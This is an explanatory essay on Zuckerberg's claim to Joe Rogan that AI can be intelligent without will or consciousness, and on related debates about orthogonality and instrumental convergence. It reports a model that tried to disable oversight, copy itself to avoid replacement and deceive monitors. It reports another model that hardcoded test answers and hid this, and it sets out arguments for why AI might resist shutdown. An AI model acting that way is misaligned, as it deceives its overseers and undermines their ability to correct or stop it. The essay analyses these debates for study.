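# Mark Zuckerberg's remark to Joe Rogan that AI can be intelligent without will or consciousness

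## What Zuckerberg said, and what he was answering

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook and runs Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and trains its own AI models. On 10 January 2025 the comedian Joe Rogan released a conversation with him as episode 2255 of his popular interview podcast, *The Joe Rogan Experience*. A little after the two-hour mark of the nearly three-hour episode, Rogan said that people fear an AI that becomes sentient and acts on its own. Zuckerberg answered in part that people conflate intelligence, will and consciousness, and that today's chatbots have intelligence without the other two. The remark lasts less than two minutes, but it bears on one of the main disputes about AI risk, which is whether a machine that is very good at reaching goals will also develop goals that nobody intended.

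Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals, whoever sets them. Zuckerberg uses "will" to mean having a goal of one's own that directs what one does. Consciousness means having experiences. "Sentient" refers to consciousness, though Rogan used it, as many people do, for a machine that escapes its makers' control. The idea of conscious AI was already familiar to the public. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* reports that in 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, was conscious and had feelings, and that Google fired him.

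A chatbot is a language model that answers a prompt and then does nothing until the next one. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no human input between steps. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, a few months before Zuckerberg spoke to Rogan.

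### The conversation

The two men turned to AI after discussing virtual reality and smart glasses. In Speak AI's *#2255*, a machine-made transcript of the episode, Rogan described technology as a march nobody can stop and hoped the right people would control AI "when it becomes God". Zuckerberg replied that AI would be a god only if one company or government controlled it. If only one person had a computer and the internet, he said, that person would have inhuman power over everyone else, but once everyone has them, people are on a roughly equal footing. He used this to argue for open source, meaning that Meta publishes its models for others to download and build on. He also thought spreading AI evenly was the best way to keep it from getting out of control.

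Rogan didn't accept this as an answer. He said people worry about what happens if AI "becomes sentient and it goes on its own", not about whether everyone gets a share. He pictured a superior intelligence, running on quantum computers and nuclear reactors, that makes human beings obsolete, and he added that AI was already learning to write code.

Zuckerberg responded first to the last point. He predicted that in 2025 Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could do the work of a mid-level engineer, and that over time AI would write much of the code in Meta's apps, including the code for its AI. When Rogan asked about jobs, Zuckerberg pointed out that farming once occupied most people and now occupies about 2%, and he guessed that AI would likewise free people to do creative work and work shorter hours.

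He then returned to Rogan's fear without prompting. He said the question was whether AI is a different kind of thing that really does make people obsolete. People had believed that of every earlier technology, he said, and this time they might be right, but he guessed that if AI stayed open and widely available, everyone would simply have "superpowers" and there would be no "runaway thing". He made the remark directly after this, introducing it hesitantly as perhaps "a different take on the question".

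Zuckerberg said that work on AI had produced an interesting philosophical finding, which is that "people conflate a number of factors into what makes a person a person". He named intelligence, will and consciousness, and said that we think of them as "somehow all the same". In his view, we assume that anyone intelligent must also have "a goal for what you're trying to do" or some sort of consciousness. He gave Meta AI and ChatGPT as counterexamples. He said such a program sits there until someone asks it a question, applies "a ton of intelligence" to the answer, and then "just kinda shuts itself down". He called this "intelligence that is just sitting there without either having a will or consciousness".

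He granted that nobody would have found this obvious in advance. But he said that people anthropomorphize these systems, and that science fiction leads them to expect that a super smart machine will "want something or, like, be able to feel". Rogan interrupted him after the word "And", so Zuckerberg never stated whatever conclusion he meant to draw about future machines.

### Rogan's counterexample

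Rogan interrupted with a good point. He said ChatGPT had "tried to copy itself when it found out it was being shut down" and had tried to rewrite its own code, "unprompted". Zuckerberg had not heard of this. His first reply, before he had seen any details, was "it depends on what goal you give it". He added that there were all sorts of weird examples of this kind.

Rogan had his producer bring up a six-day-old article about safety tests of o1. According to the article, the testers had told the model to achieve its objectives "at all costs". The model then tried to disable the mechanisms meant to oversee it, tried to copy itself so that a newer version would not replace it, and behaved deceptively when monitoring systems stepped in. The testers' instruction undercut much of Rogan's claim that the model had acted "unprompted", and Zuckerberg responded to that point first. He said you have to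 be careful what guardrails, or limits, you give these systems, especially if you tell them to succeed at all costs. Rogan answered that this was what frightened people, because a rival power such as China would give that instruction on purpose.

Zuckerberg's reply, "It depends on what goal you give it," fits his remark about will reasonably well, since it implies that the goal came from the testers and the machine had none of its own. But the reply departs from the picture of an idle chatbot that answers a question and stops, because the system in Rogan's story had a task and took steps to prevent its own replacement.

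Zuckerberg seems to have felt some of this, because he next distinguished two generations of models. The first is "sort of like a chatbot" in that it takes a prompt and gives a response. A reasoning model, he said, builds a tree of possible responses, and may run a thousand or a million queries to map out what it could do, and what it could do after that. This is a loose account, since reasoning models commonly write out one long chain of working. Such models cost more to run and are more intelligent, and with them, he said, "you do need to be very careful" about the guardrails. He called for this extra caution within three minutes of using the chatbot as an example of intelligence without a will.

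Zuckerberg gave two other reasons for calm. The first was that reasoning models would, for now, need a great deal of computing power, which a company or a government with a data center has but a phone or a pair of glasses does not. He weakened this point by adding that such systems might become ten times more efficient in a year. The second was his answer when Rogan asked what would happen if someone connected AI to quantum computing. Zuckerberg said he was no expert, and that most people thought useful quantum computers were at least a decade off.

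But his main defence was the one he had started with. He said that all software has security holes, and that someone who went back a few years with today's knowledge of them could break into any system. AI will be able to find such holes too. To stop it from "going kind of nuts", he proposed putting AI everywhere, so that the AI protecting one system can hold off the AI attacking from another. He compared this to guns, which people own partly to defend each other, and said nobody would want one person to have all of them. He doubted that anyone could lock the technology down, and said that trying would leave it with the big companies and a Chinese government that steals it from them. He conceded that some adversaries would get open models as well, and said the answer was to build AI into all the systems they might attack.

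Rogan had set this argument aside at the outset, when he said that distribution was not what people were afraid of. The argument also does not depend on the remark about will. If defensive AI can contain a hostile system, it can do so whether the hostility comes from a human user, a badly chosen instruction or the machine itself. If it can't, ChatGPT's lack of a will is little comfort. Rogan did not challenge the argument and called the position realistic and pragmatic. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Zuckerberg about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he again favoured distributed AI with checks and balances, according to the summary in *Mark Zuckerberg on AI's Job Impact, Government Regulation* (2026). That August he set out his hopes for AI in a 6,500-word essay, "The Future is for Everyone", which Platformer called facile and self-serving.

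### How far to trust the wording

The transcript is machine-generated and full of errors. "Meta AI" appears as "Meh Sai" and o1 as "chat gbt01", and stray syllables replace ordinary words throughout. The speaker labels are also unreliable. In the passage about defensive AI, somebody says "AI wars" and somebody objects that these aren't wars, but the transcript attributes both lines to Zuckerberg.

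Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan confronted Mark Zuckerberg with AI going rogue* gives a second version of part of the exchange. It matches Speak AI's text on the substance of Rogan's story, including the words "unprompted" and "at all costs", and on Zuckerberg's contrast between a single response and a tree of them. But its quotations are tidier than speech, and they include a phrase, "a step beyond the first generation of models", that is not in Speak AI's text. They also leave out "it depends on what goal you give it", so Zuckerberg appears to have answered Rogan only by explaining reasoning models.

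Rude Vulture omits the remark about will and consciousness, so the remark's wording depends on Speak AI's version. This is less of a concern because Zuckerberg used both nouns twice, once in his list and once in his conclusion, and the surrounding sentences make sense only with those words.

Zuckerberg's claim was fairly narrow. He reported a finding about the chatbots that existed in January 2025, and said it breaks the assumption that intelligence brings a will or consciousness with it. He plainly meant this to count against the fear of a runaway machine, since he offered it as another take on that question. But he said only that intelligence need not bring a will, and did not predict that future AI will lack one. He also did not call intelligence, will and consciousness "separable", a word he had used a year and a half earlier in a fuller version of the argument.

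### The 2023 version

On 8 June 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman published an interview in which he asked Zuckerberg whether he worried about the existential risks of AI. Fridman had in mind Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that a superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. The transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, is also machine-generated but much cleaner. In it, Zuckerberg first says that when serious people raise a concern that large about your work, you have to think about it. He had concluded that current models were far from superintelligence, and he worried that attention to such remote dangers would draw effort away from nearly certain harms such as fraud and scams.

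Then he took the conversation "in a somewhat different direction". He used the same phrase with Rogan at the same point in the argument, so this was evidently a recurring thought of his. He told Fridman that people conflate intelligence with autonomy in debates about safety, and that one might scale up intelligence a long way without running into the dangers people describe.

His model for this was the human brain. He said the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, does the thinking but is "not really calling the shots". An older, more primitive structure is in charge, and the neocortex predicts and reasons for it, helping a very simple brain plan how to satisfy a few basic impulses. In his account, the neocortex has no free will or autonomy of its own. He said it was "not out of the question" that people could likewise build systems far more intelligent than any neocortex that still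 serve as tools, as a kind of extension of the neocortex.

The analogy is less reassuring than Zuckerberg made it sound, because a neocortex joined to a handful of simple impulses is a human being, and human beings have wills. The analogy supports the idea that reasoning power and the source of goals can be different parts of a system. It leaves open what happens once somebody connects the two, which Zuckerberg went on to say was where people needed to be careful.

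His example there was the virus. He said "relatively simple and unintelligent things that have runaway autonomy" can do a lot of harm merely by spreading, and he meant biological viruses as well as computer ones. Intelligence and autonomy are therefore "somewhat separable things", a phrase he used twice. His argument on Rogan's show lacked this example of autonomy without intelligence. Combined with the idle chatbot, which has intelligence without autonomy, it makes a better argument for keeping the concepts apart than either example does alone. But the virus also shows that something can run out of control without will or consciousness, which won't reassure a listener who is afraid of runaway AI.

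Zuckerberg said that if he were a policymaker, he would build on this distinction. He said intelligent systems could greatly improve people's lives and raise productivity, but autonomy should be governed before anyone builds systems that can "make a lot of decisions on their own" or gives them goals. He acknowledged that how to do this was still a research problem. When he spoke to Rogan, he referred to "will" instead of autonomy and added consciousness to the things he distinguished from intelligence. He didn't repeat his policy advice, and said only a few words about guardrails.

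He had given an intermediate version of this view in April 2024, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that people are biased towards thinking intelligence is tied to life. Current systems seemed to him to be heading towards a point where "intelligence can be pretty separated from consciousness, agency, and things like that", which made AI a very valuable tool. He hedged more than he would with Rogan, saying he doubted that anyone had a clear enough definition of consciousness or life to settle the question, and that the direction of the technology was very hard to predict. Patel also asked how he would react if a future Meta model lied because it thought nobody was watching, a scenario similar to the story that Rogan surprised him with nine months later. Zuckerberg said it was an interesting question how to tell deception from hallucination, the tendency of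 language models to make things up. He said the deception that worried him most was people using AI to spread misinformation.

### What the press reported

Hardly anyone noticed the remark at the time. Meta had announced the end of its fact-checking program three days before the episode, and The Zuckerberg Files' *Zuckerberg Announces End of Fact-Checking Program* filed the announcement and the episode together as one event. Fortune (2025) led a report with Zuckerberg's wish for more "masculine energy" in corporate culture. Dyos (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg slams Apple on innovation during Joe Rogan podcast*, covered his complaint that Apple had invented nothing great in a while. His line about AI and mid-level engineers did spread, and another Fortune (2025) article was still repeating it two weeks later. Sportskeeda's *Mark Zuckerberg makes dire prediction on AI replacing "mid-level engineers"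 by 2025* presented Rogan's words about people becoming obsolete as a worry about employment, though Rogan had been talking about a sentient AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI risk closely and writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, also did not comment on the remark. In that week's issue, *AI #99* (2025), he summarised the segment as the usual pitch for open source. He enjoyed the moment when Rogan brought up the self-copying model, and thought Zuckerberg "seemed nonplussed" by it. He concluded that Zuckerberg was not taking seriously what it would mean to have superintelligent AI, and had not thought it through despite many opportunities, including the interview with Patel, or else was keeping his thoughts to himself.

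## Does a chatbot show that intelligence needs no will or consciousness?

Rogan cut Zuckerberg off before he reached a conclusion, so any full statement of his argument has to supply the ending. Going by the transcript from Speak AI and by the fear he was answering, it runs roughly like this:

1. Chatbots such as Meta AI and ChatGPT are intelligent.
2. A chatbot answers a question, then stops and does nothing until somebody asks another. So it has no will and no consciousness.
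3. Therefore something can be intelligent without having a will or consciousness.
4. People fear a runaway AI because they assume that a smart enough machine will want things for itself.
5. Therefore their fear rests on a mistake.

Few people would now deny that chatbots are intelligent in the sense of solving problems that others set. It is harder to infer that they have no will from the fact that they sit idle between messages. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and when it produces a marker that ends the answer, the program around it stops running it and waits. With a few more lines of code, a programmer can have the program send the model a new message, such as "carry on with the task", every time it finishes. The model is equally intelligent either way. The stopping is therefore mostly a feature of the program, and is little evidence about the model.

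If the chatbot nevertheless has no will, it proves that intelligence can exist without one, since a single example is enough to show that something is possible. Zuckerberg explicitly claimed only that this is possible.

A chatbot is much weaker evidence that very capable AI will probably lack a will. It is some evidence, because companies trained a good deal of intelligence into these systems without getting machines that start projects of their own, and many people would have guessed otherwise. But the companies had set out to make something that answers questions, and what later systems are like depends on what companies want next.

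The chatbot is no evidence that AI is safe, which is the conclusion that would have calmed Rogan. A machine without a will can still carry out a malicious or careless instruction.

### The orthogonality thesis

People who worry about AI had separated intelligence from motivation long before Zuckerberg did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning one that a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill is useful for any end, so having a lot of it doesn't determine which end a mind has. One of his imaginary AIs cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another only about calculating digits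 of pi.

He allows a few exceptions. A very dim system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with a strong desire to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long. His view is also compatible with moral truths that would move any fully rational being who grasped them, since an AI could be superb at planning and never grasp them. He claims only that these combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it might still be very hard to give a superintelligence the goal one had in mind.

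Bostrom starts from the same complaint as Zuckerberg, that people anthropomorphize machines, but his thesis is about which goals a mind has, while Zuckerberg's remark is about whether it has any. Every point on Bostrom's graph represents an agent with some final goal, so a chatbot with no goals, as Zuckerberg takes it to be, has no place there. One can accept Bostrom's claim but not Zuckerberg's by holding that all real intelligence involves goals, which could be of any kind. It is also possible to accept only Zuckerberg's, by holding that a machine can be smart without goals but that any smart machine with goals will come to have good ones.

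Zuckerberg and Bostrom both deny that a smart machine must want what people want, but they draw opposite conclusions because they have different human motives in mind. Zuckerberg was answering a fear that AI would have bad motives, such as the wish to take over. Bostrom was thinking of good motives, and he warns that nobody can assume a superintelligence will have benevolence, humility or a distaste for riches. He also supposes that somebody will build a machine with a goal, and argues that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and remove threats, which he calls instrumental convergence. That argument doesn't apply to a machine with no goal. So the premise the two men share is comforting only if builders leave goals out, and a chatbot from January 2025 can't show whether they will.

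### Earlier versions of the reassurance

Several scientists had reached this comforting conclusion before Zuckerberg, and they supported it with an argument from evolution, which he left out. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Natural selection is competitive, he argues, so the human brains it produced combine reasoning with an urge to beat rivals and amass resources. An AI that people design need not have that urge. It could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an old comic strip, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat. Pinker compares fearing AI to fearing that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off cattle.

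In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence provides the means to a goal, not the goal itself, and that AI never needed to evolve a survival instinct. They add that not all clever animals seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, and Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone explains more of this than intelligence does. LeCun worked for Zuckerberg at the time as Facebook's chief AI scientist, so he is one plausible source of the idea, though Zuckerberg named none.

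In *A Thousand Brains*, his 2021 book on the brain and machine intelligence, Jeff Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can guide a journey but has no desire to go anywhere. He argues that drives come from older parts of the brain, so engineers who copied only the neocortex would have to add motivation deliberately. Zuckerberg made a very similar analogy to the neocortex in his 2023 interview with Fridman.

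The evolutionary argument works well against the fear that a machine will crave power as an ambitious man does. It is much less reassuring about a machine that has been given a job. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, and Bostrom would agree. They also write that robots will remain under our command even in the worst case, but that doesn't follow if we set the goal badly. Hawkins points out that nobody would send construction robots to Mars and be content to find them lying in the sun, so somebody will give them motivation and will have to get it right.

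Pinker did address the problem of a badly chosen goal. He considered an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, and he called such stories self-refuting. He argued that they require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but too dim to see what people meant, even though working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. His own distinction between being smart and wanting something weakens this argument, because a machine could know what people meant without wanting to do it. Chatbots usually do act on the intended meaning of a request, which supports Pinker's view. But companies train them extensively to do this, so it is hard to credit intelligence alone.

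In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a newer version of this argument in nearly Zuckerberg's terms. He writes that unless somebody asks today's systems something, "they’ll just sit there impassively until the end of time". He blames confusion over the word "goal", which covers both the fixed drives of an evolved creature with a sense of self and the narrow targets that people program into software.

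### Wanting as steering

Nate Soares thinks a machine that pursued a narrow target persistently enough would behave no differently from one that wanted it. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI. In November 2023 he posted *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in response to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that those who had predicted otherwise should admit it.

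Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many different obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals, whatever was going on inside. A chess program already has a little of this quality, since it steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent moves. The program does nothing until the opponent moves, so it sits idle as Zuckerberg's chatbot does, but it still wants something by Soares's definition.

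Soares then argues that plans for a large engineering project go wrong in ways nobody can list beforehand, so a system that wandered off towards something new at every setback would never finish. To finish, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to the same target, which is what Soares means by wanting. On this view, being bad at long projects and seeming to want little were the same trait in the AI of 2023.

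Soares calls the connection almost tautological, which is also the argument's weakness, because a tautology about behaviour can't show that a machine has a goal of its own, which is what Zuckerberg meant by will. If a model pursued one result past every obstacle at one user's request, and the opposite result just as well at another's, it would meet Soares's definition both times. But each goal would come from the request, and whoever wrote the request could change it. Such a model fits what Zuckerberg told Rogan, that it depends on what goal you give it.

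Soares makes a further claim that would close this gap. He thinks an AI trained to reach some target will very probably end up pursuing something else, most likely a mix of things that accompanied the target during training. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. The difference hardly showed until they invented birth control. If AI training goes the same way, the system will have a goal that nobody gave it, and anyone who tries to shut it down will be an obstacle to that goal. But Soares says he offers even less argument for this claim than for the rest, and we can't tell from one species how often the same thing will happen to trained machines.

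A reviewer on the forum where the post appeared thought its main point was right but obvious, and voted against including it in a collection of the best posts of 2023, partly because Soares ignored the known replies. One reply is that an AI might want a distant result and also want to act with integrity, and integrity might win when the two conflict, as it can in people. Another is that engineers might design the AI's wants so that betraying its makers never appeals to it. A third is that people might choose not to build machines that pursue long projects on their own.

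Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument at the centre of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, again defines wanting as reliable steering towards an outcome, with or without feelings. Another page of the supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, gives a small example of a goal that nobody requested. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, and users reported that it hid this from them. Yudkowsky and Soares think training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed. They also cite METR, an organisation that has found roughly exponential growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. If Soares was right about long tasks, AI was already moving beyond the passive chatbot.

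The computer scientist Lance Fortnow read the book and rejected this way of talking. In *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), he writes that a computer follows simple instructions, and that our failure to understand the complicated results doesn't show that it wants anything. He attributes an AI's apparent pursuit of goals to its training and says it is "not evidence of independent agency". A reader asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation and, if they don't, why computation can't produce something with desires. That seems a fair question, and Fortnow's post doesn't answer it. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept his account of the mechanism, because their claim is about which outcomes the machine steers toward.

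Pinker comes close to agreeing with them on the definition. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explains purpose as control that changes the world, guided by the gap between the world's current state and a goal state. A machine can have purpose in this sense without evolved urges.

### Building intelligence without goals

If wanting comes with the ability to finish long projects, one response is to build AI that excels at something else. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes this with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and say that researchers have pursued it alongside intelligence because they took human beings as their model. They propose building a "Scientist AI" with intelligence but not agency.

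It would have two main parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments. It could also guard against AI agents by estimating how likely their actions are to cause harm and blocking those that are too risky.

Bengio and colleagues agree with Zuckerberg that a system can be intelligent without a will, but they don't think chatbots are such systems, and they treat building one as a research project. A language model learns by imitating people, so it may learn to deceive others and try to preserve itself, as people do. To keep agency out, Bengio's team would train the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world. They would also have it answer questions about an imagined world where it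 doesn't exist or can't affect anything. Otherwise its predictions might be self-fulfilling, as election forecasts can be. They expect more computing power to make such a system more accurate and safer, because its training objective has a single best solution.

One doubt is that people could use the Scientist AI to pursue goals. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to bring about a result, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. The whole system would then steer towards the result, in Soares's sense, even if the AI itself wanted nothing. A human could approve each step, but that is slow, and a complicated project can't be fully planned at the start. Even in chess, nobody can plan a fixed list of moves in advance that wins against every defence.

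The other doubt is whether companies would want to build AI without goals. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that making an AI more passive tends to make it less useful, and say that when models turned out a bit lazy, companies retrained them to push harder. Bengio and colleagues don't really dispute this. They say the leading companies are concentrating on agents, and they offer their own system partly as a safeguard against the agents that others will build anyway. If they are right, highly capable AI without goals is possible but unlikely to come about by default.

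### Consciousness

Zuckerberg's evidence is even weaker on consciousness. The fact that a chatbot stops between requests doesn't show whether it is conscious while answering one. People have experiences when awake even though they have none in dreamless sleep. A chatbot's own words are not much help either, because companies train these systems on human text, so they will talk like people whether or not they feel anything.

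Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Zuckerberg about almost everything else here, but they reach much the same view of consciousness. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* they distinguish having experiences from understanding things and from modelling oneself. They think a superintelligence would have to model itself extremely well, but could probably do so without experiencing anything, much as a robot arm works without blood. Their best guess is that current systems are not conscious, though they say they are "more uncertain every year". They add that their case that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on this guess.

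Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the danger of an AI comes from its competence. If you inspected a program and found that it would form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, learning that it was also conscious would not change your prediction. So Rogan was mistaken to tie the fear to AI being "sentient," and Zuckerberg's denial of consciousness, even if correct, doesn't make AI less dangerous. Consciousness does matter to whether people could wrong an AI by mistreating it.

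The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who wrote the Noema essay on the mythology of conscious AI, also holds that intelligence and consciousness are different. He associates intelligence with doing and consciousness with feeling, and thinks we assume they go together everywhere because they go together in us. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, in which case no chatbot is conscious, even while it is answering a question. If he is right, Zuckerberg's conclusion is also right, but for a reason unrelated to a program shutting itself down.

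In their 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up fourteen indicators of consciousness from leading scientific theories. Their working assumption, which Seth doubts, was that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfied the indicators. One indicator is agency, which they describe as learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals. An AI that works through a long task by itself comes closer to meeting this indicator than a chatbot that answers one question.

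## Why a system with a given goal may seek power without wanting it

When Rogan told Zuckerberg about a model that tried to copy itself, Zuckerberg answered that it depends on what goal you give it. Instrumental convergence is the claim that such behavior depends on the goal much less than one might expect. An instrumental goal is one a system pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. Money is an example for humans, since people who want very different things nearly all find it useful. If staying in operation and gaining resources are as widely useful to machines, a machine could resist its makers while doing a job they gave it, without any ambition of its own.

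In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Judged by that goal, being unplugged is a terrible outcome, because the robot would play no more chess. Omohundro predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

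The part of the argument about shutdown has four steps:

1. Someone gives a system a task that takes time.
2. If the system stops early, the task will probably remain unfinished.
3. So plans in which the system keeps running tend to do better at the task than plans in which it stops.
4. A system that is good at choosing plans for the task will therefore tend to choose one that keeps it running.

These steps don't involve fear of death or love of power. Omohundro's word "drive" somewhat obscures this. He meant only a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it, but Bostrom objected that the word suggests an inner tug. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. Bostrom adds that an AI could place no value on its own survival and still have a reason to survive. Zuckerberg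 denied that a chatbot has a goal of its own, but that doesn't answer the argument, because a person supplies the goal in step one.

These steps rely on some unstated conditions. The system has to understand that people can stop it. It also needs some way to prevent them, which a chatbot that only writes replies mostly lacks. Resisting has to help the task more than it hinders it, and the task must not include stopping on request. Bostrom also points out that software can make exact copies of itself, so the survival of any one copy may not matter much as long as something continues to pursue the task. By this logic, an AI should resist being replaced by a system with a different goal much more than by one with the same goal.

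A modest task isn't necessarily safe either. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again to be slightly more certain of the number, and then gather resources to check even more thoroughly. But this requires a machine that keeps pursuing tiny gains in certainty because no other action serves its goal better and checking carries no penalty, and few real systems are like that.

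### A worked example

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the informal argument into theorems, partly to answer people who attributed such worries to anthropomorphism, among whom they cite LeCun and Zador. They used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each state a reward, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies tend to have in common across different reward functions.

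In a small example in the same spirit, an agent can either let people shut it down, ending in a state called Off, or stay on and move to any one of three other states, A, B and C, where it remains. Its goal depends only on the state it ends in. Suppose we know nothing about that goal, and draw the values of the four states independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest value, so Off is best with probability 1/4 and staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on could lead to *n* different outcomes, it would be best with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% for 99 outcomes.

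The theorems hold without random draws. Take any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states, and Off gets the highest value in only six. The other 18 favour staying on. Turner and colleagues mean roughly this when they say that "most" reward functions favour an action. They compare each reward function with all its rearrangements and count how many favour the action.

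They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Off is worth 0.5 on average, while an agent that can pick the best of A, B and C gets 0.75. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power, even though power isn't part of any of the reward functions. The video game Pac-Man has the same structure on a larger scale. When a ghost catches the player, the game freezes on one final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's real score.

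The result has limits, several of which Turner and colleagues state. It concerns optimal policies in finite models, and they note that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. The shutdown result also assumes an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run. An agent that looked only one step ahead, with values drawn as above, would have no bias against shutdown. Most importantly, companies don't choose goals at random. A designer who wanted the agent in the example to accept shutdown could give Off the highest value. Turner and colleagues reply that designers may find it hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking, but their theorems don't establish this conjecture about engineering.

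Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend this reasoning to trained systems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) sets out their argument and rejects its main assumption. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training determines what a system values only in the situations it has encountered, and that every reward function consistent with the training is equally likely. The counting argument then applies again in any new situation. Thorstad replies that somebody who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about albino snakes, and that today's models also apply what they have learned to new cases. He seems to be right, but a model could just as well carry over a habit of finishing whatever it starts.

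### Gallow's criticism

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, called Sia, has desires picked at random, and asks which choices would be rational for her. He thinks Bostrom fails to separate the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few people think trying to get it is worth the time and risk. If Sia's only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just keep you waiting.

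Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The three-in-four result above holds only when the agent gets to choose again after staying on. If chance picks between A, B and C instead, the agent has to compare Off with an average of the other three, and the odds are exactly even if the values are spread symmetrically.

Gallow finds that bias too. In one of his examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day for many days, and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because at least one of the later prizes is likely to appeal to her more. But he shows that a bias towards having more choices later is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either end the game alive or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time she survives. If her desires are random, she is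 more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices, even though it may well kill her.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and another towards acts that leave less to chance. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Even when a bias favours an act, that act may still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Gallow concludes that convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

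Other philosophers have challenged the argument's foundations. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible.

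One can reply to Gallow that nobody will deploy an agent with random desires in an unspecified situation. A company that gives an agent a month-long project has fixed the goal and much of the situation, and most ways of finishing the project require the agent to keep running. Gallow's results count heavily against the claim that nearly any possible mind would seek power, but less against the four steps above, which begin with a particular task.

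Thorstad's criticism applies more directly to those steps. An agent can have several goals, and one of them might be to respect what people want. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working but also prefer to stop when told to. He argues that the four steps lead to catastrophe only if one also assumes that the agent will care very little about human wishes, even when people state them emphatically.

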